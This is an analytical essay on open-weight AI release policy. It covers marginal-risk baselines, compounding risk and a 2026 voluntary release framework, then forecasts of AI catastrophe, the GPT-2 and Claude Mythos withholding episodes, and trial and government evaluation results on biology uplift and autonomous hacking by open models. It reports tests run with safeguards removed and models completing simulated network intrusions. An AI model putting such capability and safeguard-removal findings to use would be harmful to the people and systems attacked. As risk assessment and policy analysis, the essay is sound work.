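Almost any capable model looks dangerous against the baseline without AI, and so would search engines by a similar standard. The three-month baseline makes almost any model look harmless. It also encourages circular reasoning, because if every developer publishes on the grounds that a rival soon will, their own decisions make that prediction true.

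Comparisons with closed models can mislead because what attackers can get from a closed model depends on its safeguards as well as its capability. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 that did not refuse harmful requests, to represent what an attacker might extract by getting around the safeguards. Assuming that attackers can do this is cautious, but it makes gpt-oss look less risky by comparison. Kapoor and colleagues warn against the opposite mistake of assuming that a closed model's safeguards work.

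Small differences in score also mean little, and a release decision should not depend on whether a model is a point ahead or behind. On the test of practical know-how, the version of gpt-oss trained for misuse scored one point higher than o3 in the study by Wallace and colleagues, who used a near-final version of the model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) instead reports gpt-oss 1.2 points behind o3.

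The right baseline depends on who is deciding what. A developer with one finished model should normally compare it with the best open model, because withholding it can prevent only the harm it would add. A legislature considering a law on open weights has to accept that existing models will remain in circulation, but it shouldn't take future open releases for granted, because the law would change those. If it uses the three-month baseline, it assumes that its own law will fail. That may be realistic for foreign developers, but the legislature should state the assumption and give evidence for it.

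### When small increases add up

Suppose a regulator allows any release that adds no more than 5% to the risk left by the last one. Releases that each add the full 5% would all be allowed, but the increases compound. After fifteen such releases the risk would be 2.08 times its original level, and after thirty it would be 4.3 times.

Raman and colleagues call it "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy" to judge open models only against earlier open releases. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* compares this to boiling a frog slowly. Even Wallace and colleagues, whose results helped OpenAI decide to publish gpt-oss, warn that a series of open releases could reach dangerous levels without any single large step.

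Imprecise tests make the problem worse. Some scores in the gpt-oss study had margins of error several percentage points wide, so such a test could easily miss a 5% increase. Fifteen successive increases of that size would roughly double the risk, yet each test could find "no significant difference".

However, the objection applies only if each release adds to the risk. If fifteen developers publish models that match the best one already available, the risk may hardly change. People who accept the objection also disagree about what to do instead.

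A regulator could use a fixed baseline, such as the best open model on a certain date. If the regulator allows a total increase of 50% over that baseline, the ninth release in the example is the first to exceed the limit. The ninth developer then has to withhold a model that adds only 5%, while people can still download the other eight. The developer could fairly object that withholding it prevents very little. A fixed baseline therefore works better as a signal for governments to strengthen defences or agree on limits for everyone than as a test for one company's model.

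Another option is an absolute threshold. The 2025 report recommends that developers or regulators set a stable level of tolerable risk before they consider marginal risk. Because users can remove an open model's safeguards, Raman and colleagues want its threshold to be well below expert ability, for example halfway there. Gpt-oss and every other model that OpenAI tried would have exceeded that level on the test of practical know-how. Unlike a marginal test, an absolute threshold can lead to the conclusion that all the available models are too dangerous. But a high score on a multiple-choice test doesn't necessarily mean that a model would be much help in a laboratory, so whoever sets the threshold has to show that crossing it matters.

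Supporters of open release can also claim credit for defensive gains. Suppose each release raises the risk by 5% but also helps defenders reduce it by 3%. After fifteen releases, the risk is about 32% higher instead of 108% higher. If defenders reduce it by 4.8% each time, it stays about the same. These gains need evidence just as the harms do, and they must come from the open release itself, so flaws that a software company would have fixed anyway with a closed model don't count.

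### The framework of November 2026

In November 2026 Tse and colleagues published a voluntary framework that combines several of these ideas. They work at Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and at Z.ai, the developer also known as Zhipu.

Under the framework, developers should simulate the worst an attacker could do by modifying the model, much as OpenAI did, and compare the model with existing tools and closed models. The framework also has absolute limits. An open model should count as crossing a limit at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because its developer gives up control of it.

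The developer then places the model in one of three zones. It can publish a green model in full, should stage the release of a yellow model or limit access to vetted users, and should suspend the release of a red one. Tse and colleagues also want developers to review periodically whether small increases in risk have added up. Their example of a careful release is Z.ai's own GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners evaluated the model first, then the company widened access, and it published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

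The framework decides how much checking a model needs by comparing it with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them should get the most intensive tests and an outside audit, while one "well below" them needs only simplified evaluation. This could be too lenient, because the best open models usually trail the closed ones by months. A model could therefore be more dangerous than anything else people can download and still qualify for the lighter checks. The absolute limits would prevent some of these mistakes, but only if the lighter checks could reveal that the model had crossed one.

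The limits also depend on how well society can withstand and recover from harm. That makes sense for a service in one country, but published weights are available everywhere at once. A model might be tolerable in a country whose hospitals have good computer security but not in one whose hospitals lack it. Tse and colleagues recognise that the answer depends on "the resilience of the receiving society", but they don't explain how a developer should choose among societies.

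The framework lets the developer choose the zone using its overall judgement, and Z.ai has a commercial interest in publishing its models. Still, it is a real improvement on practice in 2025, when DeepSeek and Alibaba released models similar to gpt-oss without presenting comparable evaluations, as Petropoulos and colleagues point out. Outsiders can now at least ask Z.ai which zone it chose for a model and why.

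### Where the test puts the burden of proof

The marginal-risk test creates a presumption in favour of whatever is already in the baseline. The first developer to publish a model with a new dangerous ability has to justify the whole increase in risk, while a developer who publishes an equally capable model a week later has almost nothing to justify. Developers therefore have a reason to wait for another developer to publish first. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking made OpenAI's case easier in this way, though nothing suggests OpenAI was waiting for them.

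The test leaves open which side should prevail if the results are unclear. Kapoor and colleagues want governments to consider further intervention once researchers have reduced the uncertainty and shown that the added risk is significant. Until then developers may publish, so the burden of persuasion falls on those who want restrictions. Producing much of the evidence falls to independent researchers and the governments that fund them, even though developers know their models best. Bengio and colleagues give developers more of that work, because they think developers should evaluate the risks before releasing open models. With gpt-oss, OpenAI produced the evidence and also judged whether it was good enough.

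Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not weigh the added risk of a release against its benefits, or count what people lose if a developer withholds a model. Both sides should measure these benefits and losses against the same baseline as the risk. If DeepSeek's model already gives attackers most of what Kimi K3.1 Pro would, it also gives defenders, researchers and dissidents much of what they would gain from Kimi. Moonshot therefore can't argue that its release adds little danger because a similar model exists and still claim the full benefits of openness. A critic who argues that withholding Kimi would prevent a great deal of harm should accept that people would also lose a good deal without it.

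## Reasoning about harms that have not happened

As far as anyone knows, nobody has started a pandemic with the help of an AI model, and no company or government has used a monopoly on powerful AI to make itself impossible to remove. A developer can compare one model's test scores with another's, but there are no past cases of either catastrophe to compare. People who fear these catastrophes have to argue from theory, history, expert forecasts, or risk models that break a disaster into steps.

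### Arguments from theory

A harm that has never happened can still be well understood. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) gives the example of asteroid impacts. No asteroid has ended a civilisation, but scientists can estimate the risk. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to estimate how often large ones happen. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them calculate how big an impact would raise enough dust to ruin harvests worldwide.

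Theoretical arguments about AI rarely come with such numbers. A typical argument is that a model able to find software flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark made this point in April 2026, the day before the company announced its hacking-capable model Claude Mythos Preview. Critics of centralised control argue just as simply that the sole holder of a powerful tool can use it against everyone else. Both arguments show that a harm is possible and roughly how it would happen, which is enough reason to look for evidence. But neither is evidence of how often attackers would succeed, or of whether courts and rivals would stop an abusive monopolist.

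Theorising about the future also tends towards pessimism. In a passage quoted in Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the economist Tyler Cowen points out that destruction is much easier to describe than how people would adapt. He thinks the future looks worse the longer someone reasons about it from a blank slate. That is a good reason to give less weight to how vivid a scenario is, whether it describes a plague or a tyranny.

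### Analogies with the past

People can get almost any probability out of history by choosing what to compare AI with. Alexander gives two examples. None of the hundred or so major inventions since agriculture has killed humanity, which suggests that the chance of AI doing so is about 0%. But by his count, an intelligent species has given rise to a more intelligent one that wiped it out about a dozen times, which suggests a chance of about 100%. Members of the online forum LessWrong call this "reference class tennis".

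Both comparisons are weaker than they look. If each of the hundred inventions had carried a 3% chance of killing everyone, there would still have been about a 5% chance of surviving them all. And if any of them had killed everyone, nobody would be alive to examine the record. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten objects to the comparison between species, arguing that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but would struggle to get rid of the mice around them.

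Critics of centralised control also argue by analogy. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, argue from the history of technology that the greatest risks come from people who use it to accumulate power and wealth. They distrust AI executives who want to profit from bringing people fire and also "be trusted as the firefighters". Because this pattern has already occurred, we can use it to decide what to watch for. But it is a poor guide where AI differs from earlier technologies in important ways, for instance if a model gives one person abilities that used to require a team of specialists.

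### Asking experts for a number

The most elaborate attempt to forecast such catastrophes was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. It brought together 169 people, including specialists and "superforecasters", who have a record of predicting world events accurately. For several months they tried to persuade one another, with rewards for accuracy and good arguments. Narayanan and Kapoor report the participants' estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

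| | A quarter of estimates were below | Median | A quarter of estimates were above |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Almost 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

Hardly anybody changed their mind. The results show that informed people disagree enormously and that many of them do not dismiss the danger, but can't show who is right.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had answers. Superforecasters and specialists did about equally well overall, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, superforecasters had given chances of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% that models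 would reach the scores they later achieved. The specialists had given 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. The superforecasters' lower estimates of the risk therefore deserve less deference than they did in 2022, although people who underestimated AI progress might still be right about whether AI will kill anyone.

Forecasts are more useful for policy when they cover both the fear of AI catastrophe and the fear of authoritarianism. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a newer panel that was asked to estimate the chance that AI would directly kill over a tenth of humanity and the chance that leading economies would slide into authoritarianism. For many of its questions, the panel considered different speeds of AI progress separately.

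### Multiplying the steps

Analysts can also estimate the risk of a disaster one step at a time. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) do this for cyberattacks by estimating how many groups would attempt a certain kind of attack, how often each would try, how likely each stage would be to succeed, and how much damage a success would do. They start with attackers who hardly use AI, then ask experts how these figures would change if the attackers used a model with given test scores. A computer then repeats the calculation many times with values from the experts' ranges to produce a range of possible damage.

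Suppose twenty groups each try an attack once every two years, and the attack has four stages with success rates of 40%, 40%, 20% and 10%. Each attempt then has a 0.32% chance of success, which means about one successful attack every 31 years. Help that guaranteed success at the first stage would make successful attacks 2.5 times as frequent, while the same help at the last stage would make them ten times as frequent. A risk model can therefore show which abilities matter most, even if nobody trusts its final figure.

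There are good reasons not to trust this estimate. If the experts had put all four success rates at twice their true values, the true frequency would be one successful attack every 500 years. If AI doubled all four, there would be one about every two years. Multiplying the rates is also wrong if the experts estimate each stage separately but a few skilled groups can manage all of them. And a low estimate for one scenario gives little reassurance about routes to disaster that nobody listed. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that data on harm from AI are scarce, so most of their inputs come from expert judgement. The estimate is still better than a single guess because people can check each part of it. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and damage stays the same, its makers have to find out what they got wrong.

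People have made similar calculations about the overall risk of losing control of AI. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, puts the chance of catastrophe at about 1.6%, but warns that averages are misleading when the inputs might be wrong by several orders of magnitude. The average is still usually the right number for deciding on precautions. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 20%. We probably live in the safer world, but the overall chance of catastrophe is about 2.1%, which is the figure to compare with a threshold for action.

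### Narayanan and Kapoor against the probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor think no estimate of the chance of extinction from AI is good enough to guide policy.

1. A government that limits people's freedom owes them an explanation, and should not do it because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. Anyone who wants to restrict open models because of a 10% chance of extinction therefore has to justify the 10%.
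2. There are only three ways to justify a probability: past cases, a reliable theory of how the event would happen, or the judgement of someone with a good record.
3. There are no useful past cases. Animal extinctions and the industrial revolution tell us nothing about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.
4. There is no reliable theory either, because the outcome depends on technical progress and politics, which nobody can model like the path of an asteroid.
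5. Nobody can check a forecaster's judgement of very rare events. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. It would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that the first is better on one common scoring rule, and about a trillion on another.
6. The estimates are probably too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. One popular scoring rule also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who calls an event impossible if it then happens.

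They conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development, and prefer policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible.

The points about past cases, theory and track records are strong when the subject is extinction but weaker for smaller harms. Criminals attack computers every day and epidemics have happened many times, so these cases provide a starting point for estimating what a capable open model would add. The argument therefore doesn't settle whether Moonshot should have published Kimi K3.1 Pro.

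The claim that the estimates are too high is less convincing. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that forecasters might also underestimate the risk, but set this aside because they think the burden of proof lies with people who want to restrict freedom. That is a reason to demand more evidence from one side, but it doesn't show whether the estimates are too high or too low.

Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion also goes further than their premises. They write that restrictions on AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and promise to argue this elsewhere. But as a reader commented under the essay, people who can't estimate the risk can't easily know that a policy would raise it. The same reader asked why policies should have to help if the risk is negligible but not if it is high. Another pointed out that policymakers need to know how much a policy would change the risk, and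 they can't learn that from a single probability of doom.

Governments can also make decisions without estimating probabilities. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, agrees that there is little empirical evidence about catastrophe, but recommends other ways for policymakers to handle uncertainty. Minimax regret, for example, requires people to say how good or bad each outcome would be, but not how likely it is, so they would still have to judge whether a pandemic or a permanent monopoly would be worse.

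### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Alexander accused Cowen of the "safe uncertainty fallacy", his name for the argument that because nobody has any idea what will happen, everything will be fine. Cowen had written that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press or of fossil fuels, that extinction from AI was a "distant possibility" like every other imagined future, and that we should "take the plunge".

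In reply, Alexander imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody would be reassured by not knowing what it would do. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want and giving each a 1% chance would not help, since someone could halve the estimated danger just by listing two hundred. He also recalls doctors who said early in the Covid pandemic that there was "no evidence" that the virus spread between people, and who treated this as reassuring even though no one had studied the question yet.

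The fallacy is just as easy to commit about centralised control. Someone who supports a licensing authority on the grounds that nobody can predict how it would behave in twenty years is also treating an unknown risk as a small one.

Alexander's own remedy is less persuasive. He suggests assigning 50% to a statement we know nothing about. But "the aliens want uranium", "the aliens are missionaries" and "the aliens will kill us" can't each have a 50% chance if only one of them can be true. Complete ignorance doesn't justify any particular probability, high or low. Alexander puts the chance of extinction from AI at 33% after thinking about it a lot, but he doesn't show how he got there, so the essay gives a sceptic no reason to adopt it.

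Narayanan and Kapoor don't commit the fallacy, since they want governments to prepare for a range of risks. A government that read their essay and did nothing would commit it. With the error-cost threshold at 2.5%, leaving access open amounts to betting that the danger is less than 2.5% likely.

### Pascal's mugging

The opposite mistake is to accept any argument that predicts a big enough catastrophe, however unlikely. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet, which holds $100, and promises to bring you a trillion dollars tomorrow. If you think there is even a one-in-a-billion chance he is telling the truth, the offer is worth $1,000 on average, so you should apparently hand over the wallet. If you say the chance is smaller, he can promise more.

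Narayanan and Kapoor see this danger in arguments about extinction. Some people count the loss of everyone who might ever live as almost infinitely bad, and conclude that even a minuscule risk of extinction should always be everyone's top priority. They also worry about arguments about finite disasters. If billions of lives are at stake, even a 1% risk would seem to justify drastic measures, such as stopping AI development.

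But 1% is much larger than one in a billion, and people often act on chances far smaller than 1%. Murray and colleagues mention an American aviation rule requiring that failures that would prevent a safe landing happen less than once per billion flight hours. Nobody calls this a mugging, because engineers can support such figures with tests and records of how parts fail. The mugger has no such evidence, and his promise gives you no more reason to expect a trillion dollars if you hand over the wallet than if you refuse.

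We can ask anyone who warns of a catastrophe what evidence would make them think it less likely, and why their proposal would reduce the risk rather than increase it. A biologist who fears engineered viruses might worry less if novices with an AI model did no better in a laboratory than novices without one. Someone who fears a permanent monopoly might worry less if outsiders could inspect the monopolist and replace its managers. If neither can name any such evidence, we may reasonably decline to act on their arguments.

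### Which claim is extraordinary?

Sceptics about AI danger often say that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. This is true if "extraordinary" means very improbable to begin with, but it is easy to make either side's claim sound extraordinary. It seems extraordinary that a computer program could help kill millions of people, but also that everyone on Earth could have an expert assistant for any purpose without anyone ever using it for mass murder, or that a few companies could control such assistants for decades without abusing them. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten used the phrase "null hypothesis football" for the way each side assumes its own view is true until somebody disproves it.

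Much of the disagreement disappears if people state exactly what they are claiming. "This model will cause a catastrophe" is a much stronger claim than "there is at least a 2.5% chance that it will". Suppose the initial odds that the danger is real are one to a thousand. We would need evidence about a thousand times as probable if the danger is real as if it isn't to make the danger more likely than not. Raising its probability to 2.5% would require evidence only about 26 times as probable. That is still demanding, but a good experiment might provide it.

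Views about which AI capabilities would be extraordinary also change. In 2022 superforecasters gave only a 7.2% chance that models would reach the score they later achieved on a test of general knowledge. Anyone who rejects a danger because it requires implausibly capable AI should check that their idea of what is implausible is up to date.

### What a quiet year shows

People who doubt the danger often point out that the harm hasn't happened. How strongly this supports their view depends on how likely the harm was to have happened by now if the danger were real. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that open models pose a serious danger, and that a year without an incident is 60% likely if the danger is real and 98% likely if it isn't. The second figure is below 100% because somebody might wrongly blame AI for an attack.

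In 1,000 such cases, the danger would be real in 300, and 180 of those would have a quiet year. It would not be real in the other 700, and 686 of those would have a quiet year. So after a quiet year, the probability that the danger is real falls from 30% to about 21% (180 of 866 cases), and the sceptic is right that the year is some evidence against the danger.

But suppose the models available that year were too weak to do much harm, so the year had a 95% chance of being quiet even if later models are dangerous. Then the probability falls only to about 29%. If each further year has the same chance of being quiet, the difference grows.

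| | 60% chance of a quiet year if the danger is real | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30% | 30% |
| After one quiet year | 21% | 29% |
| After five quiet years | 4% | 27% |

The higher figure often fits AI better. A reader's reply to *why we mostly don't need to worry about AI*, a post on LessWrong, compares weak systems to kittens, which are safe to annoy only because they are weak. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* similarly argues that deaths caused by AI so far would probably imply a very low chance of extinction, but only from current technology. Likewise, the good behaviour of companies that don't yet have a monopoly is evidence only of how they behave without one.

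In a story from the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024), a patient takes ever larger doses of an experimental drug. The doctor warns at 100, 250 and 500 milligrams that the dose may not be safe, and each time the patient is fine. The patient decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies. Alexander sees the same reasoning about AI when people mock those who worried about each new size of model, on the grounds that the earlier ones "turned out to be safe".

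The patient was partly right. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the drug is harmless at every dose, and each of ten rising doses has a 5% chance of being the first deadly one. After five safe doses, the chance that the drug is harmless has risen to 67%, but the chance that the next dose is deadly has also risen, from 5% to 6.7%. So the patient can reasonably be more confident that the drug is harmless and still be more afraid of the next dose.

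### The case of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of coherent text, though it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters, and published one about a twelfth of the size. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses OpenAI feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive posts on social media, and automated spam and phishing. The company called its decision an experiment and said it might turn out to be wrong. It expected other researchers to be able to reproduce the model, so it hoped only to gain some time for discussion.

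Many academics in the field were unimpressed. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported complaints that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted publicity. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company, on the grounds that fake media had never been so easy to make and people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

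OpenAI published larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. Meanwhile, its partners tested whether the fears were justified. In one group of participants, 72% found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had picked out some of the better GPT-2 samples. Another team showed that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had built their own copies. In November, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had not seen anyone do it.

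The lack of visible misuse in the nine months before OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model was weak evidence that the model was harmless, because the public had only the smaller versions during that time. OpenAI also admitted that it could not be aware of every threat. It had a better argument for the final release. People rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the previous version, so publishing the full model would add little risk.

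The delay was not necessarily a mistake either. Some researchers had to wait a few months for a model that others were already reproducing, which may have been reasonable if the delay had a small chance of preventing large numbers of convincing fakes. The engineer Chip Huyen, quoted in The Decoder, thought the staged release did little good because the work was so easy to copy, but thought it might set a useful precedent.

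### After a false alarm

Seven years later, Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public because of its hacking skills. No major developer had held back a model as too dangerous since GPT-2, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*. Anthropic released Mythos with added safeguards two months after announcing it. The AI critic Gary Marcus pointed out that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement, had since moved to Anthropic. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus accused them of repeating the same "scare, hype, release" routine for seven years.

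A company can profit from calling its own product dangerous. Suppose a company would issue a warning for 90% of dangerous models, but also for half of harmless ones, because warnings attract attention. If we thought beforehand that a model had a 10% chance of being dangerous, the warning should raise our estimate to about 17%. If the company would warn equally often in both cases, our estimate should stay at 10%. Even complete distrust of the company gives us no reason to go below that.

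Anthropic also supported its warning by describing specific flaws that Mythos had found, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When Anthropic tested models on known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos produced 181 working attacks, while the previous model had managed two in several hundred attempts. Outsiders could examine some of these findings without trusting the company's motives. Outsiders disagreed about how bad the consequences would be, but the two experts whom Scientific American interviewed both accepted that Mythos was a significant advance. The release two months later doesn't show that the alarm was false either, because Anthropic had used the delay to let selected organisations find and repair flaws, and had added safeguards. It would be stronger evidence of a false alarm if Anthropic had released the same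 model without safeguards and no harm had followed.

In November 2026, Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful models, according to Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models* (2026). People who remember GPT-2 may fairly ask those employees for findings that outsiders can check, such as those Anthropic provided in April, but they would be unwise to assume none exist.

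## What tests, trials and attacks show about misuse

Researchers can test what an AI model does by itself, run trials of what people do with its help, and study how criminals and spies have used it. People on both sides of the dispute tend to treat one of these kinds of evidence as if it were another. But a high score on a hacking test doesn't show that any hacker has used the model, and an attack carried out through a closed service doesn't show that publishing another model's weights would lead to more attacks.

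The evidence is much better for hacking than for biological weapons. Researchers can build a fake company network and let a model attack it. Because nobody can run a realistic trial of a biological attack, studies of that risk have to use written exercises or harmless stand-ins for parts of the work.

### Biology on paper

The early trials found little evidence that language models help attackers. In January 2024 the American research organisation RAND published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a study in which small teams planned attacks. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had a language model. Experts scored how workable the plans were and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups, meaning that chance could easily explain the gap.

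OpenAI published a similar study that month, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. Half of its 100 participants had doctorates in biology and half were students. Biologists who had GPT-4 as well as the internet scored 0.88 points higher out of ten for accuracy than those with the internet alone, and students scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, but each group had only about 25 people, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. The two studies are decent evidence that the chatbots of 2023 would not have helped an attacker much.

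Later written exercises found much larger effects. Anthropic's safety report for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, described a trial in which people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%. Each average had a margin of error of 13 points, and the groups had about ten people or fewer. Anthropic decided it could not rule out a dangerous degree of help, and released the model with stricter safeguards.

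*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems relevant to biosecurity. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Those with models also outscored experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

Models now help novices answer hard questions about dangerous biology, but a written exercise can't show whether novices can put those answers into practice.

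### Biology in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) is the most direct test so far. The study randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or both the internet and language models. In the summer of 2025, they attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus.

Only four of the people with language models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of those without (6.6%). The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, and came closest to a statistically significant advantage in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

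Critics of restrictions can fairly say that the trial did not find the large effect that the written exercises suggested, but not that it showed there was no effect. With four successes against five, the results are, by a standard calculation, consistent with anything from a cut of more than three-quarters in the success rate to nearly a tripling. A trial this size could have detected a model that turned most novices into competent virologists, but it could easily have missed one that doubled a small number of dangerous people.

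There is also a long way between the test and a weapon. The nine people who finished had done so with harmless materials in a laboratory that somebody else had provided. An attacker would need a dangerous agent, a lot of it, and some way to spread it without being caught, and the trial measured none of this. (The gap cuts the other way as well. A real attacker might have years instead of weeks, some training in biology, and a better model than anyone had in mid-2025.)

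These trials tested hosted models, usually with safeguards weakened or removed, so they are only indirect evidence about open weights. They are relevant because open models catch up with closed ones. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a report by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, rated this open model from June 2026 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025. If biological skill has kept pace with overall ability, which is not certain, people can already download a better model than those in the laboratory trial.

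CAISI also put sensitive biological questions to GLM-5.2 and found that it answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models tested. The test measured whether a model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct. The result therefore supports the claim that GLM-5.2's safeguards are weaker, but it isn't evidence that the answers would work.

### How far open models trail in hacking

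Governments have tested the hacking ability of open models directly. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, estimates that they trail closed models by four to seven months. AISI gave the models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from ones a technically minded beginner could do to ones that need an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.

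AISI also ran each model ten times on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model almost seven months older. In 2025 the lag behind closed models had been six to ten months.

A lag of a few months matters because the closed models were improving very quickly. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of the hacking tasks that the best models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a four-month lag means that closed models can handle tasks 1.8 times as long, and a seven-month lag means 2.8 times as long.

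Open models are also cheaper to run. AISI estimated that a long run on the simulated network costs about $85 with either of two Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A criminal who attacks many targets and needs only a few successes might prefer DeepSeek V4-Pro, even though it is the worst of these models.

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 agree with AISI's. CAISI found the model's hacking skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known software flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it refused none of the ten attack-building tasks that CAISI gave it without giving a malicious reason.

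Later in July, the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 in the days before Moonshot published its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench but never achieved the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker likes on the target. The best closed models did so on 20 of the 41 tasks. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models.

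Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if somebody told it to and gave it a way in. One success shows that the model can complete the attack but is poor evidence of how often it would, since the true rate could be anything from below 1% to about 45%. The Last Ones also has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a planted route through the network.

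By December AISI had a much harder test. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, it reported that these two closed OpenAI models took over a hardened network with no planted attack route in every run they completed, at a median cost of $168 for the newer model. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The network still had no active defenders, OpenAI's safeguards were off, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than intended.

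These were closed models, so the result is evidence about open models only if we assume that open models will gain the same abilities. Epoch AI estimated in October that they were six to seven months behind (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). If the lag holds, an open model could do the same by about the middle of 2027. A restriction based on this forecast needs evidence for the lag as well as for the danger.

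### The release of GLM-5.3

The best test of such forecasts so far is GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced on 14 August 2026. Z.ai had trained it in controlled environments to find software flaws, but the model's skill at building attacks grew more than intended, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. On CyberGym, which tests whether models can find and confirm known flaws, Z.ai reported a score of 84.5%, slightly ahead of every closed model in its comparison. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 trailed the leading closed models but more than doubled GLM-5.2's score.

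| Model | Weights | ExploitBench score | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21.4% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 24% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 32% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 40.7% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 54.4% | Z.ai |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 57.2% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 76.5% | Z.ai |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Closed | 78.0% | Z.ai |

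Z.ai and the governments ran the test differently. According to *GLM-5.3*, the notes published with the weights, Z.ai ran three versions of each task and credited the model with whatever it achieved in any of them, which could raise its score. But Z.ai's figure for GLM-5.2 was 24.4%, only three points above CAISI's, so I doubt the method explains much of the jump to 54.4%.

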